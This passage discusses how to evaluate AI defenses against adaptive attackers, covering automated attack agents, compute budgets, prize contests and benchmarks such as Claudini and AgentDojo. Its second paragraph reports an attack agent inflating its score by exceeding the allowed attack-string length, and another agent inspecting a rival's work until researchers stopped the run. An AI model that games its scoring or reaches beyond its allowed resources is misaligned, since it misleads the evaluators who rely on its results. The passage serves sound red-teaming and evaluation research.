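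Attacks on large language models take more computation, but the greater difficulty is judging whether the agent attacked competently. An agent that fails may have faced a strong defense or misunderstood the code. Testers could check by including defenses with known weaknesses and seeing whether the agent finds them. They could also run the agent several times. If each run has an independent 50 percent chance of breaking a weak defense, all five runs will fail about 3 percent of the time. In practice, the runs may all miss the same weakness, so trying a different agent is likely to help more than a sixth run.

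Agents can also raise their score without improving the attack. *Claudini* reports that in one experiment, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions, then made the attack string longer than the rules allowed and started new runs from the best earlier result. Its training score improved dramatically, but its performance on new targets did not. Another agent inspected a rival agent's work on the same machines and tried to build on it, and the researchers had to stop the run. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to change the program that enforces the rules, and their final attacks should be tested on targets they haven't seen.

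Some agents also find stronger attacks than others. Against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, the best method from Kimi K2.6 succeeded 92 percent of the time and the best from Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 84 percent. If a benchmark switched from one agent to the other, the measured attack success rate could change by 8 points even though the target model had not changed.

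A standard automated evaluation would therefore have to specify the agent, its library of known attacks, its computing budget and the number of runs. When a better agent appears, the organizers could run it on both stored and new defenses, and keep the old scores in a separate column. This seems practical for image classifiers and open language models. For closed models, companies would have to keep old versions available and allow the tests.

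### Skill, effort and cost

When attackers are free to adapt, a defense's score partly measures their skill and effort. Suppose each attempt on either of two defenses has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success. If attackers make 1,000 attempts on the first and 100 on the second, they have a 63 percent chance of breaking the first and a less than 10 percent chance of breaking the second. A table that listed only "broken" and "unbroken" would probably show a difference between the two defenses, even though they are equally robust.

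A benchmark can fix the compute budget, as *Claudini* does, so that a method can't win just by running longer. A single budget can still favor a defense that is strong against brief attacks and weak against long ones, so Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success against computation. Fixed budgets also don't equalize human skill, since an expert limited to 10 hours will still achieve much more than a beginner with the same limit.

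Prizes attract skilled people, and when a prize goes unclaimed, readers can see roughly how much money failed to produce a break. The amounts so far have been modest. The 2025 prize fund was less than $200 for each combination of model and scenario, while a criminal who takes over a company's agent might gain far more. The prize rules also affect where contestants put their effort. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successes as well as speed and first breaks, which gave contestants a reason to collect easy successes. Paying only for the first break of each model in each scenario would shift more effort to the hard cases but yield less data for comparing success rates.

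In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's resources but strongly encourage researchers to report computation, running time and failed attempts. The lack of a limit suits a search for the worst case, since a real attacker doesn't follow a benchmark's budget. Readers have to make comparisons themselves, using the reports to check whether a defense was broken by a two-dollar agent run or by a month of expert work. But the reports depend on honesty, and researchers can easily forget the hours they spent on ideas that didn't work.

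Even when a study carefully accounts for the resources an attack needs, other researchers may learn little if it reports only that the attack worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticizes automated attackers for recording successful methods without the conditions that made them succeed, so defenders learn that an agent failed but not why. AgentDojo's test of restricting an agent's tools gave a more useful result. Debenedetti and colleagues identified the cases where the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, so the next designer knows which cases require a different defense.
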